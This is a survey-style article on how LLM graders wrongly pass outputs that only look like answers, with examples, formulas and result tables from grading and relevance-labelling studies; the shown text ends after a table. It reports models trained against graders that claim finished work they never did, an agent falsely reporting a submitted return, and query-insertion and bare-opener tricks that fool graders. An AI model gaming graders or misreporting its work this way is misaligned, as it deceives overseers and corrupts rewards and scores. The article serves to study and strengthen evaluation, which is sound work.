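# How LLM graders credit outputs that only appear to meet a requirement: restated instructions, templates and claims of completion

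## How an LLM grader reaches a verdict and where surface content enters

An LLM grader is a large language model that decides whether another model's output meets a stated requirement. Research papers also call it a judge, a verifier or a generative reward model. Developers use one when a task has too many acceptable answers for a program to check by matching strings, and when people would take too long to read all the outputs. The verdicts are used to calculate benchmark scores and to monitor agents, which are models that use tools to act on files, databases or websites. They are also used as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever scored well.

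LLM graders sometimes pass an output that looks like a correct answer but lacks its substance. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives a medical example. A patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. One requirement is that the model ask where the patient lives. The model says that guidelines differ between regions but never asks where the patient lives, and the grader still marks the requirement as met.

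### The grading call

A grading call is a single request to the grader. The developer's software builds a prompt from the task, the candidate output and a standard for judging the output. The grader writes a verdict, which the software converts into a number. Grading systems differ mostly in the standard they use.

For a question with one right answer, the standard is usually a reference answer, a known correct answer that the grader receives for comparison. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the call as a function:

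$$J(q, a^*, o) \rightarrow \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a^*$ the reference answer and $o$ the output. A YES gives a reward of 1 and a NO gives 0. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used much the same setup for trivia questions and told their graders to reply only "correct" or "incorrect". This should be the easy case, since the grader only has to compare two answers and doesn't have to solve anything.

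Open-ended tasks have no single reference answer, so developers write a rubric for each one, a list of weighted criteria that the grader marks as met or not met. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) prints the full prompt for its grader, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The prompt contains the conversation, a numbered list of criteria with their points, and an instruction to check the last response against all of them. The grader returns true or false for each criterion. The prompt forbids explanations, so the grader never has to identify the sentence that met a criterion.

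Other designs send the grader one criterion per call. *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, does this and allows three verdicts: met, unmet and cannot assess (*Autorubric* (2026) prints an abridged version of the prompt). The prompts in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) do the same, and one of them requires a short reason along with the 0 or 1. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the grader can answer "partially meets" when a response touches on a requirement but stays vague. A yes-or-no grader would have to pass or fail such a response. Some calls include neither a reference nor a rubric. A template from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, opens with one fixed question, such as whether the response reinforces a user's belief instead of giving accurate information, and then gives the task and the submission.

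Graders have more to examine when they judge agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript (the complete record of messages and tool calls) from the outcome (the state of the environment at the end). A flight-booking agent may end by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gave graders the transcripts of customer-service agents and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each grader answered true or false and gave a confidence level. Graders of phone agents often work from screenshots, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that they wrongly passed some attempts in which a screen only resembled the target screen.

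Surface content enters when the grader compares the output with the standard. Surface content is text that resembles what a criterion asks for but lacks the required content, which is the information or action needed to meet the criterion. A sentence can look like a match because it shares vocabulary with the criterion. One template in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* includes the instruction to go by "meaning and evidence, not keyword presence", apparently to prevent this mistake. But the default prompt in *Autorubric* lets a submission satisfy a criterion implicitly, through context or tone. This is sensible because good writing leaves a lot unsaid, but it also lets the grader fill in what the writer left out.

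A grader can discover that a written answer fails to meet a requirement by reading it, because it has the whole answer. A file or booking made by an agent is stored elsewhere, so the grader has to rely on the transcript. If the transcript includes the results of the tool calls, the grader may find evidence there. If it includes only the closing message, the grader has only the agent's claim that the work was done. The correct verdict would then be "cannot assess", which many grading prompts do not offer.

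### From verdicts to a score

A rubric yields one verdict per criterion, and a training run needs one number per output. Wang and colleagues use a normalised weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}, \qquad g_j \in \{0,1\}$$

The rubric has $m$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 if not. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so $g_j = 1$ means that the fault is present. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so an output that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1.

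One of their examples comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. A user has a sore neck from leaning over a phone. Three of the criteria give +9 for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, +6 for advice to text less and call more, and −5 for failing to recommend professional help if symptoms such as numbness appear or get worse. If these three were the whole rubric, a response that gave only the posture advice would score (9 − 5)/15, or about 0.27. A response that gave neither piece of advice and didn't recommend professional help would score −5/15, or about −0.33.

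Passing a positive criterion $j$ raises $R$ by $w_j$ divided by the total positive weight, whether or not the required content is there. The harm from an undeserved pass depends on how the verdicts are combined. Anthropic describes schemes in which every grader must pass an output, weighted schemes and hybrids. If every grader must pass the output, one undeserved pass does no harm as long as another check fails the output, but in a weighted sum it always raises the score.

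### Four outputs that fail and one that passes

Suppose a task asks for a report that states a study's sample size and names one of its limitations. The study enrolled 412 adults, all at one hospital. The rubric has one criterion for the sample size (weight 6) and one for the limitation (weight 4). The table gives five outputs, the score each deserves, and the score each gets from a grader that accepts surface content.

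| Output | Form | Deserved score | Score from a misled grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The matter to report is how many people took part in the study, and one limitation of it." | Restatement | 0 | 1.0 |
| "The study enrolled 412 adults. Limitations:" (and then nothing) | Template | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| "This report clearly states the sample size and names a limitation, so it meets both criteria." | Compliance claim | 0 | 1.0 |
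| "I have written the report and saved it as report.docx." (no such file exists) | Completion claim | 0 | 1.0 |
| "The study enrolled 412 adults. All of them came from one hospital, so the result may not hold elsewhere." | Required content | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A restatement repeats or paraphrases the question, the task or the criterion. A template gives the form of an answer, such as an opener, a heading or a field, without its substance. A compliance claim is a sentence in the output that says a requirement has been met. A completion claim is an agent's statement that it has finished the task. Compliance and completion claims sound alike, but a reader can refute a compliance claim from the surrounding text, whereas refuting a completion claim requires checking the work itself, for example by looking for the file the agent says it created.

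These outputs are simpler than what graders meet in practice, though not by much. Wang and colleagues report a physics task that asked for the derivation of a probability distribution. A model trained against the grader replied that it had presented the derivation, written at least 7,000 words and met the rubric criteria. This response received 1.000, while a rival that wrote out actual formulas received 0.648. In another of their training runs, a model answered a question about solid-state drives with a list of things to discuss and examples to provide, supplied none of them, and got 30 points out of 30. That output is a template, but its bullet points also read like copied criteria, so the forms can overlap. As an example of a completion claim, Advani describes a retail agent that tells the customer it has submitted a return request when there is no return in the system.

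If the report incorrectly gave the sample size as 214, it would still contain the kind of information requested, unlike surface content. Fan and Yoon use the same example to make this distinction, saying that a response with an incorrect sample size covers the requirement but does not satisfy it. The grader needs the study or a reference answer to catch the wrong number, whereas it only needs to notice that there is no number to catch surface content.

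Two similar errors are distinct from this one. An output may contain instructions to the grader, such as a demand for full marks, and pass because the grader follows them, but none of the four failing outputs above contains such instructions. A grader may also generally favour longer or more polished answers, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) discusses as verbosity bias, but the longer answer may well contain the required content.

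### Counting the errors

Counting a grader's errors requires a reference verdict, usually from a human expert. A true positive is a pass for an output that deserved to pass, and a false positive is a pass for one that should have failed. A true negative is a fail for an output that deserved to fail, and a false negative is a fail for one that should have passed. The same terms apply to single criteria. In the example, a grader misled by the template gives a true positive on the sample size and a false positive on the limitation.

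Two ratios follow from the counts:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

The false-positive rate is the share of truly failing cases that the grader passes. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that are deserved. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses sensitivity, the probability that the grader passes a correct response, and specificity, the probability that it fails an incorrect one. The false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. A developer who has estimated sensitivity and specificity can correct a reported score for the grader's errors.

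People most often quote agreement, the share of items on which the grader and the human give the same verdict, rather than either of these ratios. Agreement can be high even when the grader passes almost every output of one bad type.

| Type of output | Number | Passed by the grader | Same verdict as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 900 | 882 | 882 |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 80 | 8 | 72 |
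| Templates | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 909 | 955 |

The grader agrees with people on 95.5% of the outputs, and its precision is 97%. But its false-positive rate is 27%, which is an average of 10% on ordinary wrong answers and 95% on templates. If templates made up half of the outputs and the rest kept the same proportions, the same grader's agreement would drop to about 51%. So a figure for agreement or false positives means little unless the reader knows which failing outputs were in the test.

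Real graders show the same masking. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models grade feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils. It compared their verdicts with those of human experts on the feedback that six of the models had written. Most graders passed more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so this weakness barely lowered overall accuracy. A grader at those two limits would agree with the experts on about 91% of items, and one that passed everything would agree on 92.5%. (The paper uses "precision" for the share of a model's feedback that is valid, which describes the model under test, not the grader.) The invalid feedback was mistaken advice or advice about code that did not exist, so the study is evidence that agreement can hide leniency, but not that graders have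 a particular weakness for surface content.

Zhao and colleagues gave graders outputs that consisted only of an opener or a punctuation mark. All such outputs are wrong, so every pass is a false positive. They also measured the graders' agreement with human verdicts on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, had a kappa of 0.88 but passed the bare phrase "Thought process:" on 90.9% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.90 and passed the phrase on 21.1% of them. A smaller grader that the team had trained to reject openers also had a kappa of 0.90 and never passed the phrase. The kappas were close despite these large differences, presumably because a model that is trying to answer seldom submits only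 an opener, so the 500 responses included few or no such outputs.

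## Answers that repeat the question or the task wording

Restating the task is the easiest way to appear to answer it, because the task supplies the words. Developers of essay-scoring software encountered this problem long before anyone used a language model as a grader. *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data* (Higgins, Burstein and Attali, 2006) describes it in Criterion, a commercial essay-scoring program from the Educational Testing Service. Some students submitted "copied-prompt" essays, which consisted entirely or mainly of text pasted from the essay question. The paper classes these as bad-faith essays because the student has deliberately avoided the task.

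An essay that only repeats its question can easily pass a check for topic. The team measured the similarity of two texts by turning each into a list of weighted word counts and taking the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions. One of their detectors compares an essay with its own question and with a set of other questions, and accepts the essay as on topic if its own question ranks among the closest few. A pasted question would match its own question best, so it would pass. The team therefore handled bad-faith essays separately, reasoning that they also differ from honest ones in length and vocabulary. The detector that Criterion used at the time missed between 19% and 40% of bad-faith essays, depending on the exam. Those figures combine pasted questions with irrelevant musings, so they don't give a rate for pasted questions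 alone, and they don't show that pasted questions earned good marks. The team wanted the software to refuse to score such essays even when the score would have been low.

An LLM grader doesn't work by counting shared words, so it may detect that a copied question answers nothing, but this seems to depend a good deal on what it has to compare the output with.

### Repeating the question to a grader that has the answer

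In their trivia experiments, Thakur and colleagues replaced the model's answer with one of four dummy answers: a reference answer copied word for word, "Yes", "Sure", or the question itself. A grader should always pass the copied reference answer and fail the other three.

The graders mostly rejected the repeated question. They accepted "Yes" and "Sure" more often, and Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, accepted a significant number of the dummy answers. The researchers guess that a grader given an output unrelated to the question may grade one of the reference answers by mistake, but they did not test this. Some graders also erred in the other direction and failed answers that exactly matched the reference list.

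Llama-2 70B's agreement with people on real answers was respectable but well below that of the best graders. The team measured agreement by Scott's pi, which discounts chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does but estimates it from the two raters' pooled verdicts. Llama-2 70B had a pi of 0.69, compared with 0.88 for the best graders and 0.96 for human raters against their own majority verdict. The dummy answers therefore confirmed a weakness that pi had already suggested. Such a weakness is much harder to see in the percentage of matching verdicts. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, although its pi was only 0.59.

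The same paper contains a simple model of leniency that shows what a single agreement figure leaves out. It assumes that a grader applies the standard correctly with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guesses, calling the answer correct with probability $P_+$. A wrong answer then passes only if the grader guesses and guesses "correct":

$$\text{false-positive rate} = (1 - P_c)\,P_+$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the paper's estimates and covers ordinary wrong answers to the trivia questions, not the dummy answers.

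| Grader | Scott's pi | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% |

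When Llama-2 70B disagrees with the standard, it has almost always passed a wrong answer. JudgeLM 7B, which its developers trained specifically for grading, has a slightly lower pi but errs by failing correct answers. Llama-2 70B passes wrong answers more than five times as often as JudgeLM 7B, although the two graders' agreement with the standard is nearly the same.

Strong graders made a different mistake, often accepting answers that left something out. Among the errors in 900 answers from a small Llama model, the two best graders, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, rejected 98.3% and 96.6% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. They rejected only 33.9% and 23.3% of answers that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" without saying which Edward. Both graders were much better at noticing a conflict with the reference answer than at noticing that part of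 it was missing. This problem is related to giving credit for surface content but is not an example of it, because a vague answer, unlike a repeated question, has some of the required content.

### Putting the query into a passage that doesn't answer it

The other line of experiment comes from search. To evaluate a search engine, engineers need labels that say which documents are relevant to which queries, and many now get those labels from an LLM. The grader receives the query and a passage, with no reference answer. In 2024 Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models in this role on 4,222 passages that search systems had retrieved for 129 queries. Judges at NIST, the US standards institute, had already labelled every passage on a four-point scale:

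- 3: the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer
- 2: it has some answer, perhaps unclear or hidden among other material
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query
- 0: it has nothing to do with the query

A passage counts as relevant only if it scores a 2 or a 3. The NIST judges rated 33% of the passages relevant. With a basic prompt that gave the scale and asked for a number, GPT-4 rated 53% relevant, and the judges agreed with only 56% of those labels. Cohere's Command-R+ rated 84% relevant, and the judges agreed with 39% of those labels. GPT-4o was the exception, rating 32% relevant, and the judges agreed with 69% of its "relevant" labels.

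The team read the false positives and found that many contained the words of the query but nothing useful to the person searching. For the query "business architect role definition", GPT-4 accepted a passage that doesn't describe what a business architect does. The passage contains questions about what the role involves, what the career path is and which certifications are available, each followed by a heading such as "Business Architect Career Path".

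To test whether the wording itself was responsible, the team started with irrelevant passages. Some consisted of 100 words drawn at random from the Brown corpus, a 1960s collection of American English, with one passage for each of 53 queries. Others were real passages that both the NIST judges and the grader under test had labelled 0, with 50 for each combination of grader and prompt. The team then inserted either the whole query at a random point or each of its words at separate random points, which should leave the label at 0. In one example, the query "where does the welsh language originate from" interrupts an encyclopedia entry about the surname Welsh.

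The team used a basic prompt, a rationale prompt in which they asked the grader to explain its label, and a utility prompt in which they asked how useful the passage would be to somebody writing a report. The table gives the share of passages that GPT-4 labelled above 0.

| Prompt | Nonsense + whole query | Nonsense + separate words | Real passage + whole query | Real passage + separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
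| Basic | 30% | 26% | 32% | 46% |
| Rationale | 17% | 6% | 24% | 20% |
| Utility | 11% | 8% | 40% | 40% |

GPT-4 labelled all of these passages 0 before the insertion, so the added words account for the change. The worst result came from the basic prompt with the whole query inserted, where GPT-4 gave about 26% of the nonsense passages a 3, the label for a passage that contains the exact answer. GPT-4 did better on nonsense under the other prompts, where its mean error implies that nearly all the raised labels were 1s. Under every prompt, GPT-4 raised more labels on the real passages than on nonsense. The gap was widest under the utility prompt, where it raised 40% of the labels on real passages, against 11% and 8% on nonsense. Most of the raised labels on real passages became 1s, and at most about 6% of those passages got a 2 or a 3 in any condition.

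For all the graders, the paper reports the mean error over the three prompts, measured as the average distance from the correct label of 0. The next table shows this error and, for the original, unaltered passages, the average share of the query's words that appeared in those each grader correctly rejected and in those it wrongly passed.

| Grader | Query words, correctly rejected | Query words, wrongly passed | Mean error, nonsense + query | Mean error, real passage + query |
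|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Command-R | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Command-R+ | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

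For every grader, the wrongly passed passages contained a larger share of the query's words than the correctly rejected ones. Their share was also slightly larger than that of the passages that deserved to pass, which was 0.73 or 0.74 for every grader. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, infers from this pattern that lexical cues can influence the verdict more than the text's meaning does.

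That may be right, but the word shares alone are weak evidence for it. A passage that discusses a subject without answering the question will still use the subject's vocabulary, and a grader could pass it because of the subject rather than the words. GPT-4o's false positives had the highest share of query words of any grader's, yet it gave nonsense passages a 0 every time and reacted least to an insertion in a real passage. The insertion test is better evidence because it changes only the words, and it shows a large effect in some graders and almost none in others. On the nonsense passages, the 70B Llama model did worse than the 8B one, and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

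Overall agreement with people did not predict the errors very well either. Across the 27 combinations of grader and prompt, Alaofi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 between Cohen's kappa and the mean error on the insertion tests. Better agreement tended to go with fewer errors, but it accounted for less than half of the variation in them. The basic prompt was the clearest mismatch, with good kappa but poor results on the insertion tests. Alaofi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which matching words swayed human judges, so the fault is not unique to language models.

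### Graders tested since then

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, using a prompt from the 2024 study, and found very little effect. They inserted the query or its keywords one to three times at the start, middle or end of a passage, which was either scrambled words or ordinary text picked at random from a collection of 8.4 million passages. GPT-4o gave a score of 2 or 3 to at most 1% of the passages in every condition. Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 6% in all but one condition, where it gave a 2 to 22.3% of the scrambled passages that had the keywords at the end.

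This is good news about the crude version of the trick, but the test was easier than the 2024 study in two respects. Tamber and Lin count only 2s and 3s, whereas most of the labels that GPT-4 raised on real passages in 2024 were 1s. Their passages were also picked at random from millions, so each was likely to be unrelated to the query. The non-relevant passages in the 2024 study, on which GPT-4o still made some errors, came from search results for the same query and were close to the subject even before words were added.

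In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (July 2026), Vo, Sanderson and colleagues tested such passages again with two open-weight models from 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, as graders. They inserted the query phrase, in English, Arabic, Irish, Hebrew, Russian, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese, into passages from the 2022 half of the same search collection. They count a false positive when the grader rates a passage as more relevant than the human judge did, but they do not give the denominator for their rates, so the rates are not comparable with those above. The relevant result is the change in the rate after the insertion.

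| Grader | No insertion | Query in English | Lowest of the 8 languages | Highest of the 8 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 27% | 25% (Irish) | 31% (Vietnamese) |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 38% | 30% (Swahili) | 38% (English) |

Every insertion raised the rate modestly, by 3 to 9 percentage points for GPT-OSS and 4 to 12 for Qwen3. (The paper's text gives lower starting rates than its table, 19% and 23%, which would make the increases about three points larger.) The rate also rose when the phrases were translated, which would not happen if the grader were matching strings of letters. Vietnamese and Thai phrases raised GPT-OSS's rate more than English ones did. The language of the phrase had a statistically significant effect, but with about 175,000 labels even a tiny effect would be significant. In the paper's analysis of variance, the choice of model, the language and their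 interaction explain under 2% of the variation in the grader's errors.

Paraphrased queries were also harder to filter out than exact copies. The team ran PromptArmor, which uses an LLM to remove suspicious text before grading. It usually left inserted queries in place, because a query doesn't look like an instruction to the grader. A modified version, told to look for queries, removed nearly all exact copies but missed some paraphrases. After filtering, Qwen3's false-positive rate for paraphrases was between 27% and 32%, compared with 26% when nothing was inserted. The filter may have caused some of this increase, because it sometimes deleted legitimate parts of a passage.

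The worst result of 2024, in which a quarter of nonsense passages earned the top label, came from one version of GPT-4 with one prompt. GPT-4o did not make that error in the same study, and the 2025 test confirms this. Coherent passages that repeat the query's wording have continued to sway graders for longer, at least among mid-sized open models. Vo and colleagues did not test the large proprietary models that lead in 2026, so their experiment doesn't show how those would do.

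### A relevant passage and a finished task

All the search experiments use relevance labels, which don't quite measure whether an output did what somebody asked. Soboroff explains that test collections for search grew out of 1960s experiments that treated relevance as similarity of topic. A judge who labels a document relevant is in effect saying that they would include it in a hypothetical report on the subject, and a passage can deserve inclusion without answering the query.

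The four-point scale partly closes the gap between labelling relevance and grading tasks. A 3 means that the passage contains the exact answer, and a 2 means that it contains some answer. A grader that gives either label to a passage whose only connection with the query is a copy of it makes the same error as one that passes an output that repeats the question. A 1 means "Seems related but does not answer", which is arguably a fair description of an entry on the surname Welsh with a question about the Welsh language in the middle. A 1 is easier still to defend under the utility prompt, because the grader is told to give a 1 if any of the information would be useful in the report. The finding that GPT-4 labelled 26% of nonsense passages 3 therefore applies quite directly to grading tasks. The shares of 20% to 46% for real passages mostly do not, because a grader asked whether those passages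 answered the query might well have said no.

The distinction also matters for the most striking figures in Tamber and Lin. When they added an unrelated sentence to the start of a relevant passage, GPT-4o gave the altered passage at least a 2 in 97.9% of cases and a 3 in 53.2%. They count both scores as successful attacks. That is reasonable for a search engine, because an advertiser or a propagandist could get text into the results by attaching it to somebody else's good answer. But the passage still contains the answer, and the scale allows a 2 for an answer hidden among other material. A grader checking whether the passage answers the query would be right to pass it. Only the 3s are clearly too generous, and even they don't give credit for missing content.

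The two tests also differ in what the grader could compare the output with. In the trivia test it had the reference answer, such as "Mark Philippoussis", which a repeated question doesn't contain. In the search test it had only the query, and a copy of the query matches that perfectly. A rubric criterion is more like the query than the reference answer. "States the sample size" describes the information that the output must contain without supplying it, so an output can repeat the criterion without meeting it. One would therefore expect restatements to earn more credit from a rubric grader than from a grader with a reference answer. The response about solid-state drives that received 30 points out of 30 for listing things to discuss fits that expectation, but it is a single output from a model trained against its grader and can't show how often this happens.

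## Reasoning openers, headings and empty fields

Thakur and colleagues' graders mostly rejected a repeated question, as one would expect of graders that had a reference answer to compare it with. A reference answer seems to give much less protection against an output that has the form of an answer and no content. Zhao and colleagues tested ten outputs of this kind:

- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon
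- the openers "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step."
- the heading "Solution", and three words that the paper treats as its equivalents in Chinese (解), Japanese (かいせつ) and Spanish ("Respuesta", which really means "answer")

The team became interested in openers when a model in one of its own training runs stopped solving problems and submitted openers instead.

It paired each output with every question in five benchmarks. Two cover general knowledge and reasoning, with 6,000 questions from Multi-subject RLVR and 5,000 from NaturalReasoning. The other three cover mathematics, with 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K, 5,000 high-school problems from MATH, and 933 problems from AIME, an American competition. Each grader therefore gave more than 180,000 verdicts.

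### An easy comparison that graders got wrong

The instructions in the standard prompt were to compare only the final answers and to reply NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A colon contains no final answer, so the grader should reply NO. In GSM8K the reference answer is a number, and a simple program that searched the output for that number would reject all ten outputs every time.

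The table gives the percentage of the ten outputs that each grader passed, averaged within each benchmark. The last column gives the highest pass rate for any one output on any one benchmark.

| Grader | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Overall | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
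| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
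| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The two Llama models did worst, and Llama 3 70B passed a blank space on 95.1% of the AIME problems. The proprietary models did much better on average, but each did worse on some benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 made almost no mistakes on general questions but passed more than a quarter of the outputs on MATH and AIME. GPT-4o and o1 passed outputs least often on AIME and most often on GSM8K.

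The GSM8K results are the clearest evidence that a reference answer doesn't reliably stop a grader from passing empty outputs. Each reference answer in GSM8K is a single number, which is about as simple as a reference answer can be, yet all seven general-purpose graders passed more of the outputs there than on Multi-subject RLVR. A model that replied "Solution" to every GSM8K problem would score 90.5% with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader and 40.1% with GPT-4o.

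Developers had trained four of the graders specifically to compare answers with references: Omni-Judge, General-Verifier, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM. The last of these is Zhao and colleagues' own grader, which they trained partly on truncated answers labelled as wrong. Specialised training usually helped, though Omni-Judge did no better than GPT-4o. Its prompt requires it to write out the student's final answer before it gives a verdict, which ought to reveal that there isn't one, but it still passed "Thought process:" on 54.1% of the Multi-subject questions. (Each specialised grader used its own prompt, so the training may not account for all of the difference between them and the general-purpose models.)

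Multi-sub RM passes about 1% of these outputs, even though its developers trained it on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, which passes two thirds of them. Presumably Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on ordinary attempts were mostly sound, and the training set contained too few bare openers for Multi-sub RM to learn to pass them.

The rates also depend heavily on which output the grader receives. The next table averages them over the five benchmarks.

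| Output | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-72B | General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 20.7 | 5.3 | 26.5 | 56.8 | 45.2 |
| Full stop | 6.0 | 1.1 | 8.6 | 66.1 | 0.5 |
| Comma | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 61.6 | 0.5 |
| Colon | 10.4 | 5.6 | 24.6 | 68.5 | 3.8 |
| "Thought process:" | 19.0 | 12.1 | 12.7 | 79.3 | 44.8 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 34.8 | 13.8 | 22.8 | 78.2 | 1.9 |
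| "Solution" | 29.8 | 10.2 | 16.1 | 82.4 | 0.3 |
| Chinese equivalent | 19.7 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Japanese equivalent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 41.0 | 0.1 |
| "Respuesta" | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 54.0 | 0.2 |

General-Verifier's moderate average comes almost entirely from two failures. On AIME it passed "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was most likely to pass a blank space or a colon, whereas GPT-4o was most likely to pass a full sentence announcing that a solution would follow. Small changes in wording also matter. On GSM8K, GPT-4o passed "Solution:" almost as often as "Solution" (36.6% and 40.1%), but it passed "The solution" only 7.6% of the time. Testing a grader with one or two such phrases therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will treat the others.

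The paper's text overstates one of these results by giving 35% as the rate at which outputs such as a colon can mislead GPT-4o. In the paper's table, the highest rate for the colon is 24.4%, and the 35.9% is for the blank space. An early version and the latest one give identical rates for the Qwen and Llama graders. The main change is in the test of ordinary accuracy. The early version used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, and the latest adds verdicts from five of the researchers, which is an improvement because GPT-4o passes about 15% of outputs that contain nothing. The newest grader in the study is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, so the figures don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

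### Larger models and repeated verdicts

Larger models didn't reliably have lower false-positive rates when Zhao and colleagues ran the same test on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest rate. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

The smallest model's good result means little because the model was hardly usable as a grader. It agreed with GPT-4o on only 56% of ordinary responses, compared with at least 91% for every other size. The 7B and 72B models are a better comparison. They agreed with GPT-4o on 92% and 95% of ordinary responses, but the 7B model passed 12.6% of the content-free outputs and the 72B model passed 66.8%. The researchers suspect the largest models solve the question themselves and lose track of the output, and removing the question from the prompt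 did lower the pass rates. The up-and-down pattern may be peculiar to Qwen2.5, since the 8B and 70B Llama models both did very poorly.

In another version of the test, the team prompted the grader to reason step by step before giving its verdict, sampled it five times, and used the majority verdict. The table compares the average false-positive rate of this method with that of a single direct verdict.

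| Grader | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 → 5.3 | 62.3 → 34.5 | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 → 34.6 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 → 43.4 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 → 30.8 | 83.0 → 48.4 | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |

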